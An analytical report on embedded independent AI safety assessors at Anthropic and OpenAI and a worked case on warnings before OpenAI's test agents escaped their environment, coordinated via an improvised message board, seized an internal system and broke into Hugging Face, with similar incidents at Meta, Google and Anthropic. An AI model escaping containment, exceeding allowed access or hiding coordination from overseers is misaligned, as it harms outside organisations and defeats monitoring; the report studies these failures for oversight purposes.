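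The experiment is unusually strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. So an AI developer that stopped paying its assessor and changed nothing else might get much less than the full benefit. Smoke is also easier to check than safety, because a second team can put another probe in the same chimney, while two competent researchers can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

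### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers now have outside assessors working in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents, had begun to receive "employee-like access". In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

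Three of these arrangements are easy to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| **Access** | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests |
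| **Right to publish** | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Its own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

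METR has the widest access of the three. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the team's working conditions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has no veto.

That improves on the terms METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic didn't block or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes favourable reviews weaker evidence even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether other reviews were blocked. If assessors wrote ten reviews, six of them favourable, and a company blocked three of the other four, 86% of the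 published reviews would be favourable instead of 60%.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give assessors employee-like access, but it has not done so yet. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which gives an employee with a complaint about OpenAI good reason not to contact them.

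OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the company chose credible groups and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily, but has not met Altman's pledge. Based on the published terms, he is right about both the credit and the pledge.

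OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities in choosing what to examine there. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but a recent potential buyer is still an awkward company to assess impartially.

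### What redaction does to a finding

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a developer's power to redact can matter, even without a veto. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

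Members of the British parliament then asked for the missing parts. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reason may be a good one, since someone worried about AI would not want rivals to have a method for faster AI research. But readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions, so what they believe depends on their opinion of METR, which can be influenced by the same loyalties as their opinion of Anthropic.

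Transluce's terms handle part of this problem better, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings. However, the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious gap. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI used but had not released, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

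*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. If assessors find that a release is unsafe, a delay would be reasonable only with a fixed limit, because otherwise the finding could be published after the release.

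All three assessors can at least explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This has already been useful. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Readers who know this won't take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

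### Whether the assessors are independent

Compared with the experiment in Gujarat, developers have changed very little except who pays. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. No second team repeats a sample of the work.

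In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

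METR's funding rules don't resolve this, because friendship and the need for future access can influence people who take no money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relations with companies shaped its process and some of its judgment calls. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission is also direct evidence for part of what Gyges says.

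METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor beholden to Anthropic would have been less likely to publish either finding. But neither finding forced Anthropic to stop anything, so they don't show what METR would do if its verdict could prevent a major release.

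A closer copy of the Indian system would have all developers pay into one fund, let a public body assign the assessors, and have a second team with the same access repeat part of the work. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified groups. METR already works with both companies, and choosing at random from four or five organisations that know each other well would not make the assessors much more independent. The second team is probably the easiest part to add. It would also ease the problem of redaction, because readers who can't see the evidence could at least learn whether two groups that saw it reached the same conclusion.

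### When the speaker's identity is evidence

One objection to hiding names is that a speaker's identity can be a good reason to believe a warning, as with the engineer who manages a company's passwords. The conference reviewers who favoured papers from top companies may have been snobs, or they may have reasoned correctly that those companies do good work. We can't tell from the experiment which is true.

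The objection is right about testimony but mostly wrong about arguments. Removing David Robinson's name doesn't change how good his argument against trial and error is. But an assessor who didn't know what job he did at OpenAI would give too little weight to his claim about rushed launches.

Forensic scientists have a procedure for a similar problem, which is that background information can mislead an examiner. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years before, but said the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Examiners do need some background, so Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015 that examiners first study only the crime-scene evidence and record what they see. They would then receive further information one step at a time, noting any change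 of mind.

An assessor of warnings could do the same. The assessor first reads only the claim, the reasons and the documents, and writes down a probability. The editor then reveals what access the person who gave the warning had, then what they stood to gain or lose, then how their earlier warnings about companies turned out. The editor reveals the name last, because by then it should add almost nothing.

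Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% chance that a company has a serious security problem, then reads an anonymous memo about a shared password. If such a memo is four times as likely when the problem is real, the chance rises to 31%. The editor then reveals that the writer ran the password system. If a memo from that person is 16 times as likely when the problem is real, rather than four, the chance rises to 64%. Anyone can see why the estimate changed and can dispute the 16. If the estimate changes again when the assessor learns that the writer is a well-known campaigner, the assessor should have to justify the change with that campaigner's record of warnings about companies. Very few campaigners have a record that anyone has scored.

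## A worked case: the warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skill and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Eleven weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had raised an alarm about the company's tests months before. To judge whether the employees foresaw the intrusion and their bosses ignored them, we need to establish what people at OpenAI knew beforehand and what evidence there is that they knew it.

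### The record before the intrusion

The *Times* story is the source for the e-mails. Business Standard published part of it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI described the earlier signs of trouble on 26 August, in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

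| Date (2026) | What happened at OpenAI | Who saw it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| "Months before" July | Two employees e-mail top executives that the newest models lack appropriate monitoring during tests. | The *Times* saw the messages. |
| Soon after | Executives answer that tests must move fast so that models come out on time. The company adds no safeguards. | Unnamed employees, at least for the lack of new safeguards |
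| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. | OpenAI's staff |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | OpenAI's staff |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system. OpenAI repairs it and restarts its hacking tests. | OpenAI's staff |
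| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The employees almost certainly sent the e-mails. It is less clear whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or only heard about it. The people who told them that nothing changed were anonymous because they were not authorised to speak, but they had also been on the losing side of the argument.

OpenAI's account of May and June is first-hand, and a company has little reason to invent alerts that it missed. It is harder to judge what OpenAI may have left out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not help with this, because the events of May were outside its scope, nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. The public therefore depends on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in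 May and June.

### What the employees claimed

According to the *Times*, the employees worried in their e-mails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced the models were or "to secure" them. Securing a model could mean stopping thieves from copying it or stopping it from doing harm, and only the second meaning fits what happened in July. The published passages give no date, probability or prediction that agents would enter another company's systems. A complaint about present practice doesn't need these details, but it can't be scored as a forecast without them.

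As a complaint, it was largely correct about the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. But OpenAI wrote that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The tests had some monitoring, since a security tool raised the alert of 27 June, so a defender of the company could dispute the word "appropriately". That defence is weak, because OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and it left out a monitor it already used for ordinary coding.

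Whether the employees were justified when they wrote depends partly on their jobs and the date, neither of which is public. Someone who ran the tests would have known which monitors were on, but someone in another department might have been repeating a rumour. Ifeng, which summarised the *Times* story at length, adds that staff had been raising concerns for months about monitoring and other security matters in tests. This partly corroborates their claim, though colleagues who talk to one another are not independent witnesses. The employees were probably justified, because their claim was about something that people inside the company could check.

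The employees' warnings are less closely connected to the July intrusion than the headlines suggest. The model behind most of the intrusion came from training that OpenAI began in May and June, so employees writing months before July could hardly have had it in mind. OpenAI also never meant to release that model, whereas the executives' answer was about releasing models on time. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. The employees deserve credit for identifying a weakness in how OpenAI ran its tests, which was still there when a more dangerous model arrived, but not for predicting a break-in at Hugging Face.

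Better monitoring might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates what following the employees' advice in the spring would have achieved, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the intrusion and, for its review, tuned its monitors to kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in June.

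### The signs of May and June

The sighting in May and the alert in June were observations, not forecasts, so they should be judged by what they gave OpenAI reason to do.

In May, agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had forbidden it. Because the agents had broken OpenAI's own rule, the company could have treated this as serious without knowing what would happen in July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that failing to notice would be more excusable, but that models messaging each other or going online is "not the kind of thing you can shrug off". This seems right. OpenAI had reason at least to find out how the agents had done it and to tell everyone who ran similar tests.

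The alert of 27 June came 11 days before agents from the same hacking test got out again. The agents had once more been using an improvised message board, and the close resemblance to July makes it easy to be unfair to the staff who were on call. Experiments on hindsight suggest writing down two or three reasons why things might have turned out differently, and there are some good ones here. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so some strange traffic would have looked normal. The activity the responders had traced was inside OpenAI's own network. There is no public sign that they had heard about what happened in May.

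These reasons excuse continuing the test that day better than they excuse the following week. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. According to the technical report, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although other responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI's staff therefore collectively knew enough to be alarmed, but there is no evidence that whoever restarted the tests did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not realise the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. Even then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own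 data was safe.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could". The LessWrong critic noticed the difference, which matters because OpenAI admits a fault only in the post, while the report says just that a quicker response was possible. The phrase about hindsight is partly fair for the alert in June but much less so for May, when the agents were already breaking a rule.

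The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either sentence. OpenAI wrote of responding earlier, not of preventing the breach. When it did respond, on 5 July, it took the compromised system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about, but within three days the agents were online again by another route. The same repair on 27 June might have failed in the same way. Halting the hacking tests until somebody understood the message board would have had a much better chance of preventing the breach, because agents in those tests carried it out.

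### What it would have cost to act

The executives' answer to the e-mails was about time, so delay was presumably the drawback they had in mind. Nobody has published an estimate of how long better monitoring would have taken.

The best available figures come from after the intrusion, when OpenAI did much more than the employees are known to have asked for. It paused part of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and rebuilt much of its security, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". One unnamed person said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Extending an existing monitor to more tests would surely have taken less money and time than all this, and part of the later expense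 and delay came from having waited.

Stopping a single test on 27 June would have cost even less. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause of a few days cost $500,000 and the intrusion cost OpenAI and its victims $50 million. If the pause would have prevented such an intrusion, it would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above 1%. Asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar would have cost less than a pause, and might have turned up the sighting in May.

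### The alarms nobody has counted

Whether the chance was above 1% depends on how often such alerts precede a serious intrusion. If one in 50 alerts like the one on 27 June does, the staff should have stopped the test, but if only one in 500 does, they were right to continue and were unlucky. OpenAI has not published this rate.

The e-mails have the same problem. Reporters went looking for warnings after the intrusion, and they found one that fitted. To know how impressive that is, a reader would need to know:

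- how many complaints about safety or security top executives received in the year before July, and what became of each;
- how many similar alerts the security tool raised in that time, and how often staff let the tests go on;
- how many hacking tests ran without the reasoning monitors and caused no trouble;
- how many employees with the same access thought that the monitoring was good enough.

The first number seems to be large. Five unnamed people told reporters that staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne. If employees complain throughout a four-year period, some complaint will come a few months before almost any incident. These complaints and the intrusion both involve lax security, but the complaints were that outsiders such as foreign governments could easily obtain the company's secrets, not that AI agents could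 escape.

One earlier warning shows what the missing cases might look like. In July 2024, three unnamed people said in a *Washington Post* story carried by the Sun Journal that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. The tests were meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and no such harm followed. OpenAI may still have rushed the tests, but anyone who lists the e-mails of 2026 as a success for worried employees should also list this warning among those not followed by the feared harm.

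Anthropic has published the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents, so the incident rate can be estimated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised three outside organisations. If each case was one run, that is about one run in 47,000. Someone who watched any single run would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, yet three organisations were harmed. This is a good argument for monitoring every run automatically, and for not treating a long series of quiet tests as proof that a company doesn't need to.

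### OpenAI or the whole industry

Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Meta model told to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website had the same name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. If every developer had the same trouble, the employees' e-mails would be a reason to worry about AI testing in general but not about OpenAI in particular.

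These incidents are not independent evidence, though. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for several developers, said breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue. At Anthropic and Meta, the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. One contractor's mistake that affects four companies is little more evidence about the industry than a mistake that affects one.

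OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after getting out of an environment that OpenAI had built and meant to keep closed, not because of that mistake. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes the incidents at the two companies as "not of the same gravity". The models also behaved differently. Google said Gemini stopped in each of its cases once it had determined that the systems belonged to a real company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Willison. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

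The companies look more alike on monitoring, which is what the employees complained about. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed its models' attacks at first, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records. Google's incidents happened in May, and the company knew about them by July. So the employees may have described a fault that most developers shared. If so, their complaint was true, but it is a poor reason to trust OpenAI's rivals more.

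The *Times* reported that OpenAI has the largest number of known cases of worrying behaviour by its models, including about a dozen in which they entered or tried to enter other organisations' systems. But a count of known cases partly measures how open each company is. Google, for example, did not disclose its incidents until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who refused to sign the company's exit papers, told the *Times* that the problem was in one sense specific to OpenAI, because its security seemed very poor and its training careless. According to Ifeng, he added that other developers were not much better. The public evidence supports both claims, but the second only weakly.

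### OpenAI's reply and its critics

OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it passed on early signs had contributed. In partial defence, it said that a company can't measure a model's capabilities with every safeguard switched on, that OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. This explains why the agents could escape, but not why so few people were watching them.

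Commenting on the e-mails, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the *Times* that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for such reports, and has slowed some of its AI development while it improves security. In the reply as reported, Pusateri did not dispute that the employees wrote or that the executives answered as they did, and did not say what OpenAI did about the complaint.

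Critics mostly blame the managers. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that people, not the AI, decided "it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing". This criticism is fair to the company as a whole, but less fair to individuals if, as OpenAI reports, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not been told what their colleagues saw.

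By the *Times*'s own account, the executives accused of having "ignored" the employees replied and gave a reason. They therefore overruled the employees, which may be worse but is different from ignoring them. There is also evidence from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until their dismissal "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had good reason to describe the company harshly, so this is good evidence that OpenAI let at least some staff speak, though not that executives followed their advice.

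In July, researchers at an outside security firm, Hacktron, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of security first belittled their methods and later apologised, and the company paid the researchers $6,500. One episode can't prove a pattern, but this one fits the employees' complaint that OpenAI either dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

### The verdicts

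| Warning | Justified at the time? | Did the intrusion bear it out? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mails: OpenAI does not monitor its tests properly | Probably | Yes, for the tests in July | The full e-mails with their dates, the writers' jobs, and a list of which monitors ran on which tests |
| The e-mails, read as a forecast that agents would break into another company | No evidence that the employees made one | Cannot be scored | A passage in the e-mails that describes such an event |
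| The sighting in May, as a reason to investigate at once | Yes, clearly | Yes, closely | The team's notes, and a record of whom it told |
| The alert of 27 June, as a reason to stop the test | Probably, but with less confidence | Yes, closely | The on-call log, and a count of similar alerts that proved harmless |
| Years of complaints that outsiders could steal secrets | Plausible, but only unnamed people describe them | No, the theme is the same but the event is different | The complaints themselves, and the company's security reviews from those years |

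The verdict most likely to change is that the alert of 27 June justified stopping the test. If the log shows that staff had investigated dozens of similar alerts that summer and found them all harmless, the decision to continue was reasonable. But the decision was much worse than it now appears if the log shows that they knew about the sighting in May.

Investigators may obtain some of these documents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena about the intrusion in August, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal records. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Among other things, METR suggests removing parts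 of a model's training data to see whether the bad behaviour disappears. That could explain the agents' behaviour, but an investigator would also need the executives' e-mails and the on-call log to learn why OpenAI let the tests continue.
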